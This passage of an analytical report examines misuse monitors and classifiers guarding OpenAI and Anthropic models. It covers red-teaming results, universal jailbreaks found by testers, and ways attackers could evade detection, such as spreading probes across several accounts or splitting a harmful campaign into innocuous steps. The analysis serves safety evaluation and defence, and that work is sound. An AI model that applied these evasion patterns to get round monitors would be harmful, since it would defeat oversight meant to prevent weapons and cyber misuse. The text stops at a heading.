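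For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the same monitor but ran new red-teaming. With training alone, the main reasoning model responded safely to 92.1% of the hard biosafety prompts, which left roughly one in thirteen for the monitor to catch. OpenAI then hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to attack the model through the API for ten days. They could share discoveries in a chat channel, and they reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work.

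Most of these reports contained some prohibited material, but OpenAI judged that only three had information specific enough to be practically useful for developing a weapon, or about one for every 127 hours of expert work. OpenAI says its monitor on the model's output would have blocked all three. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A prototype of the monitor was already running during the campaign, so the claim presumably rests on a later check with a different version, whose blocks the testers had no chance to work around.

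Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provided a much larger sample. Testers on its public platform made 28,367 attempts against ten bioweapons rubrics and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups by type of jailbreak, reviewed ten from each, and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It attributes the other two to errors in its grading. If that is right, those two were not successful jailbreaks, and the monitor missed none of the real jailbreaks in the sample.

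Sixty examples from six types of jailbreak are weaker evidence than sixty unrelated attacks, because a monitor that can handle a given type will probably catch most of its ten examples, and one that can't may miss most of them. The review is good evidence that the monitor handles these six types, but only modest evidence that it would handle a new one. If the monitor caught either all or none of the examples of each type, the review would amount to six observations, and six successes out of six would be consistent with a monitor that fails against more than a third of new jailbreak types.

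The UK institute again got further than the other testers. It found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable. OpenAI's monitor flagged the content from all but one of them. That one got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when the company published the results in August 2025. The institute had seen the monitor's design, its chain of thought and the biology policy, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer. But the institute found this attack only weeks after OpenAI had reported patching the earlier seven.

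FAR.AI came close to the same result through the API. It found a possible attack that bypassed the monitoring from start to finish but made the model's answers much worse. It also found a general technique that defeated some of the layers and could have extracted some information. OpenAI says that using it would have triggered enforcement against the account. FAR.AI told OpenAI that parts of the defence were brittle.

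### Layered defence, bans and their limits

OpenAI argues that an attacker who needs help for weeks or months can't realistically invent a new trick for every question, and so needs a universal jailbreak. Searching for one takes many failed attempts, which produce flags and lead to a ban. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak instead of using it quietly, OpenAI expects to learn of it through its bug bounty or social media monitoring and to fix the weakness quickly. It does not claim that the monitor is unbeatable.

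Even a poor monitor can expose almost every attacker who needs many harmful answers, provided that its catches are independent and OpenAI acts on the flags. If an attacker needs 20 harmful answers and the monitor catches each with a probability of 20%, the attacker has about a 1% chance of getting all 20 without a flag. But a universal jailbreak removes the independence, because if it hides the first answer from the monitor, it will probably hide the other nineteen. The monitor may then flag nothing once the attacker has found the jailbreak, so a lot depends on whether OpenAI catches the attacker during the search for it.

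OpenAI tested its enforcement process by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through it. The system put every active tester into the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI notices people who attack the model intensively and make no effort to hide. A patient attacker who mixes a few probes into months of ordinary work would be harder to spot, and the test doesn't cover that case.

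Bans also work only to the extent that OpenAI can keep people out. A banned user can open another account, and a careful one can use separate accounts for the search and for the real questions. OpenAI's list of likely tactics includes using multiple accounts, stealing accounts and returning after a ban. OpenAI has measures against repeat offenders, but the two-day test doesn't show whether they would stop a determined user.

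The problem is harder in the API, where OpenAI may see only the developer's account and not the person typing. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets developers tell it which of their users sent a request. If harmful requests recur and a developer refuses to use the identifier, OpenAI can cut off the developer's access. OpenAI says it can still be hard to tell whether a developer or one of their users is trying to extract dangerous information.

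The repaired jailbreaks are also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI patched seven attacks, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to find another. A more direct measure would be how many hours a skilled team needs to break the repaired system, and whether that number rises after each round of repairs. The GPT-5 results show at least that one team could still break it. OpenAI acknowledges that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but considers the remaining risk acceptable because of the difficulty of finding one, the bans and the quick repairs.

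A user might also avoid jailbreaks and assemble dangerous knowledge from many individually harmless answers. OpenAI considers this risk low, citing an experiment with people who had scientific backgrounds outside biology. Each participant took two one-hour quizzes, one about producing a toxin and the other about producing a bacterial agent. They used ChatGPT agent for one quiz and no AI model for the other. On the toxin quiz, participants averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without AI. On the bacterial quiz, they averaged 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without AI.

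The experiment had between 33 and 48 people in each group, and OpenAI designed it to detect only a large effect. The result makes a large benefit to novices unlikely under those conditions, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It is also weak evidence about gradual leakage, because an hour with a quiz is very different from weeks of questions across many sessions.

The 2025 evidence makes a good case that the monitor would stop most opportunistic users and slow down experts. The case that it would stop a skilled and patient attacker is much weaker, because it relies mainly on enforcement measures that OpenAI had tested only under easy conditions. OpenAI now describes its aim more modestly. In July 2025 it claimed that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. Its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra says that refusals, blocks and bans "create meaningful friction".

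### The biology figures for GPT-6 Astra

Astra still has a topical stage followed by a reasoning stage, but the topical stage now uses several classifiers. Some read text and others read the model's internal activations. OpenAI escalates a conversation if any of them flags it, which should raise recall. If two classifiers each caught 96% of biology conversations and their misses were independent, together they would catch 99.8%. The real gain is probably smaller, since both may miss a well-disguised conversation.

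The reasoning monitor also restricts more than the served model is trained to refuse. OpenAI's examples of restricted content include help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, which is close to the virologist's request. Organisations in the trusted access programme for biology can get some of this help.

OpenAI built a new test set for the Astra monitor from borderline and plausibly high-risk cases in real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in practice. On these tests, the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. This suggests that performance is stable from one version to the next, but the test material is too different to compare the results with the 83.8% figure from 2025.

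The served model's own refusals have improved more clearly. OpenAI measured them without the monitor, on a mixture of synthetic, red-teaming and real prompts:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
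| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The share of dual-use requests handled unsafely fell from 8.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.0% with Astra, while the share of harmless biology requests refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In high-risk situations, OpenAI can switch Astra to a more cautious setting that covers a wider range of dual-use requests. At that setting, Astra responded safely 97.7% of the time.

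SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards in place, using its own set of requests. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The test is a useful check because SecureBio, not OpenAI, decided which requests were dangerous. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers not counted as refusals can vary substantially in risk, so the remaining 17.1% is not a rate of dangerous answers.

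Attackers had better conditions in 2026 than in the o3 simulation. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards through an interface that showed when different stages had blocked an attempt, so they could adapt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much prohibited behaviour an attack unlocks and how far it degrades the model's abilities. OpenAI also used automated attackers against the biology and cyber safeguards. In one measured part of that work, generating Astra's responses alone took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Tests of known jailbreaks found no material regressions.

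These results are better than those for GPT-5, when the UK institute got through every layer. But they come from different testers and depend on how OpenAI defined a serious jailbreak. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

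## The same design applied to cybersecurity

OpenAI extended its two-stage monitor to cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The monitor has the same structure as the one for biology, but cyber misuse is harder to recognise and the published accuracy figures are lower.

### Why a single message reveals so little

A penetration tester hired to break into a company's network looks for exposed servers, finds a flaw in one, writes code to exploit it and checks how far the access extends. A criminal would do the same things in the same order, but without the company's permission. That permission usually exists only in a contract that the monitor never receives. The tester can mention the contract in the conversation, but a criminal can falsely claim to have one.

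According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the company's outside advisers on cyber risk thought that much authorised vulnerability research should stay available if it concerns the user's own systems, open-source software or a lab environment, and if it produces only defensive material, such as a test of a patch. A monitor can check the type of output, but it can rarely check who owns a system.

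In cybersecurity, harm also comes from actions as much as from text. A textbook explanation of how to scan a network is harmless, but an agent that runs the scan against a hospital may cause trouble without writing anything alarming.

A harmless invented example shows how much a monitor's assessment depends on its input. An administrator asks an agent which of the company's web servers run outdated software. The agent opens an inventory file that lists eleven servers and requests the version number of each. One server refers to a twelfth address, which belongs to a supplier, so the agent checks that one too. It then writes a table of the twelve servers and marks three as outdated.

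| Monitor's input | What it would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A routine request about the company's own servers | The check on the supplier's server |
| Answer | A table of twelve servers, three of them outdated | How the agent found the twelfth server, and probably who owns it |
| Actions | Version checks on twelve addresses, one of them absent from the inventory | Why the agent added an address |
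| Reasoning | A note that the twelfth address seems to belong to a supplier and that a version check is probably fine | Anything the agent did without writing about it |

The model's actions are the most reliable record of what happened, but only its reasoning explains them. None of the four inputs would show whether the supplier had agreed to the check, so even a monitor with all of them could not confirm this. OpenAI says that its monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex classifies prompts, tool calls and outputs. It does not mention the chain of thought, and neither does the 2025 description of the biology monitor.

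### Harm spread over many steps

The administrator's table would be as useful for deciding what to attack as it is for deciding what to patch. An attacker could get it in one session, ask about known flaws in the outdated software in another, and test an exploit on a private copy in a third, with an ordinary explanation for each request.

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex focuses on this kind of sustained work. It covers campaigns that combine several capabilities over time for espionage, coercion or disruption, which OpenAI distinguishes from conventional abuse such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI concluded that it should assess frontier cyber risk by operation or campaign rather than by single action. It also lists as an "under-studied" risk that attackers might break a campaign into small steps that its taxonomy treats as low-risk.

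Monitoring by account tries to recover the pattern by adding up weak evidence. In an invented case, one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each suspicious step is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the steps are independent evidence, then after *n* of them

odds that the user is an attacker ≈ (1/10,000) × 1.5ⁿ.

After one step the chance is about 0.015%, far too low to justify any action. After 20 steps it is about 25%, high enough to justify a human review of the account. However, an attacker who splits the 20 steps evenly across four accounts takes only five on each, which keeps the chance for each account below 0.1%.

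The same calculation shows why penetration testers are hard to tell from attackers. Testers take the same steps, so an attacker is no more likely than a tester to take any given step, and the ratio is 1 instead of 1.5. No amount of history would then distinguish the two, so the monitor would need outside information, which trusted access is meant to provide.

### The cyber taxonomy and what a flag does

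OpenAI's taxonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex has three main categories:

| Category | What it covers | How OpenAI trained the model to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly support an attack if someone misused it | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems, but without data theft, malware deployment or other destructive behaviour | Help as far as possible without the high-risk details |
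| Harmful actions | Unauthorised or destructive actions on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or data | Refuse or steer towards something safer |

The biology categories depend mostly on how much practical help an answer gives. In the cyber taxonomy, the line between high-risk dual use and harmful actions also depends on permission and on whose system is involved. The monitor has to apply this distinction even though it often can't check those facts.

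OpenAI also used the monitor's flags differently than in biology, where a flag normally means that the user doesn't get the response. With GPT-5.3-Codex, logged-in users had access to the advanced cyber capabilities by default, and flags mainly affected how OpenAI handled the traffic and the account afterwards. OpenAI could send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, add a strike to the account's record, or pass signs of an advanced threat to investigators. Depending on the case, it might also warn users, restrict their access or ban them. Users who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep the capabilities.

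OpenAI says the monitor was also meant to block unsafe content, so it may have stopped some responses directly. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) confirms that the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards relied on signals about the user and on switching suspicious users to a weaker model.

This approach tolerates mistakes better than blocking does, because one wrong flag needn't interrupt an honest user's work. But some harmful help may get through before the account's record looks bad enough for OpenAI to act. That tradeoff is reasonable if an attack takes weeks, but poor if a single session is enough.

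### Accuracy on hard cases

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor much as it tested the biology monitor. Cybersecurity experts labelled the hard cases for the reasoning stage.

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier, on content resembling real traffic | Above 90% | Not published |
| Reasoning monitor, on user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning monitor, on the model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

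OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, compared with 95% of biology content, allowing up to twice the miss rate.

For every 100 harmful responses in the test, the reasoning monitor caught about 89, but it also flagged about 280 harmless ones. For every 100 harmful prompts, it caught about 78 and flagged about 132 harmless ones. Recall is probably higher on responses because a response shows what help the user would get.

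OpenAI doesn't report how many of the test responses were harmful, which is needed to calculate the false alarm rate. If one in ten was harmful, the monitor flagged about 31% of the harmless ones, and if one in twenty was, about 15%, though neither rate applies to ordinary traffic.

The July 2025 biology monitor had similar recall (83.8%) but much higher precision (64.7%). The precision gap could arise because harmless security work resembles harmful security work more closely than harmless biology resembles harmful biology. But a different mix of test cases could also produce it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

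Low precision can also delay the detection of attackers. OpenAI warns that false positives add to both automated and human review and can slow the identification of malicious users. Even if a monitor flags nearly every harmful response, an attacker's account may therefore wait a long time for review.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, allows a better comparison between the two domains, because OpenAI built both tests by the same method and measured both stages together:

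| Recall, GPT-5.6 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generations | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The system missed 19.4% of the harmful cyber cases, nearly four times its miss rate in biology. OpenAI gives no precision figures for either result, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the system raised.

OpenAI also doesn't define "overall", but it most likely means that the system flagged the prompt, the generation or both. If the figures cover the same conversations, checking the prompt caught about half of the biology cases that the monitor had missed in the generation, but only about one in 25 of the cybersecurity cases. If the two checks had failed independently, overall cyber recall would have been about 95%. One plausible explanation is that neither the prompt nor the answer shows whether the user has permission, which is the deciding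 fact, so checking both adds little.

Recall on responses fell from 88.8% in February to 79.8% in July, but this doesn't show that the monitor got worse. The test cases had changed, and the February figure leaves out the topical classifier. If that classifier caught 90% of the harmful responses and the reasoning monitor then caught 88.8% of those, the system would catch about 80%, close to the July result.

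### What testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards

OpenAI paid for 3,526 hours of attacks on the reasoning monitor before the launch, using earlier models from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. For these tests, OpenAI set the monitor to block everything it classified as high-risk dual use or harmful action. The results therefore measure how well the monitor detects misuse, not the softer response OpenAI described for the product.

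In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them six harmful requests, and a full success had to work on all six. Of their 21 submissions, 6 were full universal jailbreaks and 14 were partial ones that worked on at least four requests. That averages one full jailbreak per 229 hours, but OpenAI observed that more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported no universal jailbreaks.

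The other campaign looked for gaps in how the monitor applied its policy. In 2,151 hours, testers reported 279 cases of content they thought it should have blocked. OpenAI confirmed 132 of them as misses, each after two expert labellers agreed. These figures don't give the monitor's miss rate, because testers reported only suspected failures. But one confirmed miss for about every 16 hours of work suggests that gaps weren't hard to find.

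The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours of manual work to develop a universal jailbreak that used only a single user message. OpenAI reports that it achieved "0.778 pass@200" on a set of prohibited cyber requests, without defining the metric. Pass@*k* usually means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. If *pᵢ* is the chance that one attempt at request *i* succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then

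pass@200 = the average over all requests of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)²⁰⁰.

Under this definition, an attacker with 200 attempts per request would succeed on about 78% of the requests. The figure doesn't show how often a single attempt works. If every request were equally hard, each attempt would succeed about 0.75% of the time. But the figure would be the same if the jailbreak always worked on 78% of the requests and never on the rest.

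The difference matters for account enforcement because OpenAI has many chances to notice someone who fails 132 times before succeeding, but may have none if they succeed at once. OpenAI describes the jailbreak as working "with retries", so at least some requests probably took several attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the monitor "still requires iterative hardening" but went ahead with the launch. It argues that the monitor is only one part of the safeguards, that bypassing it takes a lot of effort, and that it will patch the gaps as testers find them. The 229-hour average supports the claim about effort better than the UK institute's ten hours does.

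Account enforcement depends partly on the monitor, because the monitor's flags start the deeper review of a Codex session. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor therefore weakens enforcement too, so the two layers together give less protection than independent ones would. OpenAI also uses other signals, including threat intelligence.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. With this release, OpenAI stopped switching suspicious users to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages in some cases, but it kept the same taxonomy.

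OpenAI blocked high-risk messages from customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which it doesn't keep their traffic, unless they had joined the trusted access programme. For other traffic, it continued to monitor use and act against malicious accounts later. It probably treated the two groups differently because it can't reconstruct a campaign from conversations it hasn't kept, so it has to decide message by message.

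GPT-5.5 followed in April, and OpenAI used the monitor to restrict two kinds of frontier work for anyone outside trusted access: large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI could also apply stricter real-time blocking to accounts whose history suggested risk. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extended the High cyber rating to the Instant line for the first time.

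OpenAI says that by July the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Most of that increase must have come from blocking more kinds of activity, or from blocking activity that OpenAI had previously only flagged. Better detection alone could not have produced a tenfold increase, because the February monitor already caught more than three quarters of the harmful items in a difficult test. OpenAI describes the approach as deliberately conservative.

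OpenAI also added automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It widened its focus to include less skilled attackers who try the same attack on many poorly defended targets.

Tests of GPT-5.6 give some idea of how much the monitors add in long agent tasks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further repairs it completed none with that jailbreak.

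These tasks ran to hundreds of tool calls, which gives a monitor many chances to stop a task. If it independently stopped 1% of the calls, only about 5% of tasks with 300 calls would finish. But a monitor that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless calls would likewise interrupt about 95% of harmless tasks of that length, so monitoring every step of an agent's work requires an extremely low false positive rate.

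The UK institute's results show how far the monitor's chances can fall short of independent:

| Model | Time to develop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak with a score of 0.778 pass@200 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including agent tasks with several turns |
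| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some of which allowed long agent tasks such as exploit development |

OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 safeguards after the test, but a configuration error kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill.

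Repairs that made the system much harder to break should have increased the time a skilled team needed to break it, but that time didn't rise from February to July. Although the institute's growing experience and its inside access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards could each explain part of this, the times are still weak evidence that the repairs had solved the problem.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

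OpenAI's threat model for Astra, its first model rated Critical for cyber capabilities, includes three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage. It also explicitly covers users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole, and attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

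OpenAI made two changes for accounts it considers high-risk. It trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, and at the stricter setting the model refuses most of the dual-use help it normally gives. It also gave the monitors more context on these users. Together, the changes allow suspicious activity in earlier conversations to affect the next answer. The administrator with the server inventory would still get help under the standard setting, but the model might refuse the same request from an account with a record of trying to chain exploits.

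Both changes depend on identifying the right accounts, so they do little to stop an attacker who uses several accounts. Ordinary work could also put a penetration tester without trusted access under the stricter setting.

As in biology, Astra's reasoning monitor is only about as accurate as its GPT-5.5 counterpart, so any improvement in the safeguards as a whole probably comes from other parts, such as Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. With the monitors off, Astra's cyber behaviour scored as less safe than GPT-5.6 Sol's on real chat traffic but safer in agent tasks modelled on real use. On OpenAI's scale from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe), Astra averaged 0.970 to Sol's 0.983 on the chat traffic and 0.997 to Sol's 0.985 in the agent tasks.

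Attacks on the full system were less successful than before. OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. None produced a successful exploit. But when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added countermeasures. The four private testing organisations found no qualifying jailbreak in this domain either.

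That is the best cyber result OpenAI has published, but the jailbreak tests it reports for Astra include none by the UK institute, which broke the safeguards on all three earlier models in its record. Without a test by the institute, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would remain against the most successful attackers.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that, in addition to these safeguards, it planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first. By August, it already had chain-of-thought monitors on all internal agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation. These monitors look for risky actions and misalignment, and can prompt a security team to interrupt the work.

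OpenAI expanded misalignment monitoring again with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. But when an agent faithfully carries out one small part of a malicious user's plan, detection still depends mainly on the misuse monitor and on what OpenAI knows about the account.

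## Filters that judge the exchange without the reasoning

Anthropic guards its models with classifiers that score a conversation without writing out reasoning first. Google uses even simpler detectors on Gemini to catch cyber misuse. Neither company says these filters read the monitored model's chain of thought, so the filters are the obvious comparison for a monitor that does.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

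Anthropic's method starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The chemical-weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples for the classifier. Once trained, the classifier works without rereading the constitution, whereas OpenAI's reasoning monitor reads its policy each time it judges an answer.

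A language model without refusal training writes example questions across the constitution's categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and combining them with known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless material from outside contractors so that the classifiers learn not to flag ordinary requests.

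The 2025 design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it before the served model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer, while the model is still writing it. After each token it estimates

*p*ₜ = the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given its first *t* tokens,

and the system stops the answer as soon as *p*ₜ passes a threshold. If the virologist's answer opened with general reasons why viruses fail to grow and then moved on to specific changes to the procedure, the score might stay low for a paragraph and then rise. The virologist would see the first paragraph and no more. The advantage of this design is that the system doesn't have to hold back every answer until it has checked the whole text.

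An output classifier that flags an answer while it is being generated works only if the output then stops. During testing, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as though one tester had found a universal jailbreak.

### The 2025 test results

The best-known figures from Sharma and colleagues come from two versions of the system. The first version, a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured robustness and refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it by a cautious estimate, and 4,720 hours by the average estimate. No tester got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the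 detail of an unguarded model.

The second version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, was practical to deploy. It raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, using jailbreaks that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The 3,000 hours of human testing didn't cover this version, so they don't show that classifiers with such a small effect on ordinary refusals can withstand human attackers.

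Anthropic first deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025, on Claude Opus 4. At launch they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question did so on all eight. They needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed are smaller than those in the challenge and are designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to get past.

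For the version it was about to release, Anthropic measured how often the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer:

| Test material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Effective attacks that testers had found on an early version | 98.3% |
| Prompts from an internal study of help with planning a biological attack | 100% |
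| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of advanced virology questions | 72.3% |

The first two results show good protection against attacks Anthropic already knew about, but attackers could not adapt in either test. The last row, 72.3%, is harder to interpret. Anthropic presents it as evidence of coverage and says it didn't expect to block the whole set, because the set leaves out some clearly hazardous material. But for an honest virologist who wants answers to such questions, that figure is closer to a false alarm rate.

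Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair the classifiers by having a model generate variations on reported jailbreaks and retraining on them. It trained on the first half of about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks and tested on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. However, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. An increase of 0.38 percentage points across all traffic can therefore hide a much heavier burden on biologists.

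The speed of the repair also weakens the argument that reasoning monitors are easier to update. If generating the data and retraining take under an hour, the practical difference is small, although Anthropic says that deploying the new classifier can take days.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

The 2025 output classifier could not reliably judge answers whose meaning depended on the question. For example, "Take the second option, but leave it for twice as long" could be advice about bread or about something dangerous. Attackers found ways to exploit this weakness, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system in response.

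Attacks of this sort often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. They were concerned by the wide gap because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

The first change replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always using the prompt as context. This made attacks harder but increased computation by half, because a larger model had to process every answer.

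To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *e* of the traffic, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier's compute per exchange is 1, the system's average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that because it ran on every exchange.

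### The activation probe as a first stage

The final design replaces the cheap classifier with an activation probe. As the served model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*,

where **a**ₜ contains the activations at token *t*, **w** the weights and *b* a constant. A high *z*ₜ means that the exchange looks harmful. The served model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

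If the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average compute in the formula falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. This is the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Two details of the training mattered a great deal. First, the probe averages its score over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it. Second, Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. This helps when a harmful answer and a harmless one share an opening paragraph. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe can only learn to score it at 50%. With the weighting, the probe can treat the shared opening as harmless and react when the answers diverge.

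They tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

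In the deployed design, the probe's score counts for 55% of the final verdict on an escalated exchange and the separate classifier's score for 45%. Combining them works because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe and a classifier did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data.

The probe escalates a biology question only if the question looks like an attempt to obtain something harmful, whereas OpenAI's first stage escalates questions based on their topic.

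### How much the redesign improved

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
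|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design uses much less compute than the older one it was compared with, and this finding is well supported. If the older design used about as much compute as the one Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

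The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests. Their own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on what it flagged. It counts everything flagged, including any requests that really were harmful.

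The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance at that rate. Test conditions also differed between rounds because Anthropic replaced half the questions, restructured the rewards and put the classifiers on different models.

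No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got all eight answers from either cascade. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that exist.

### The filters on Claude Fable

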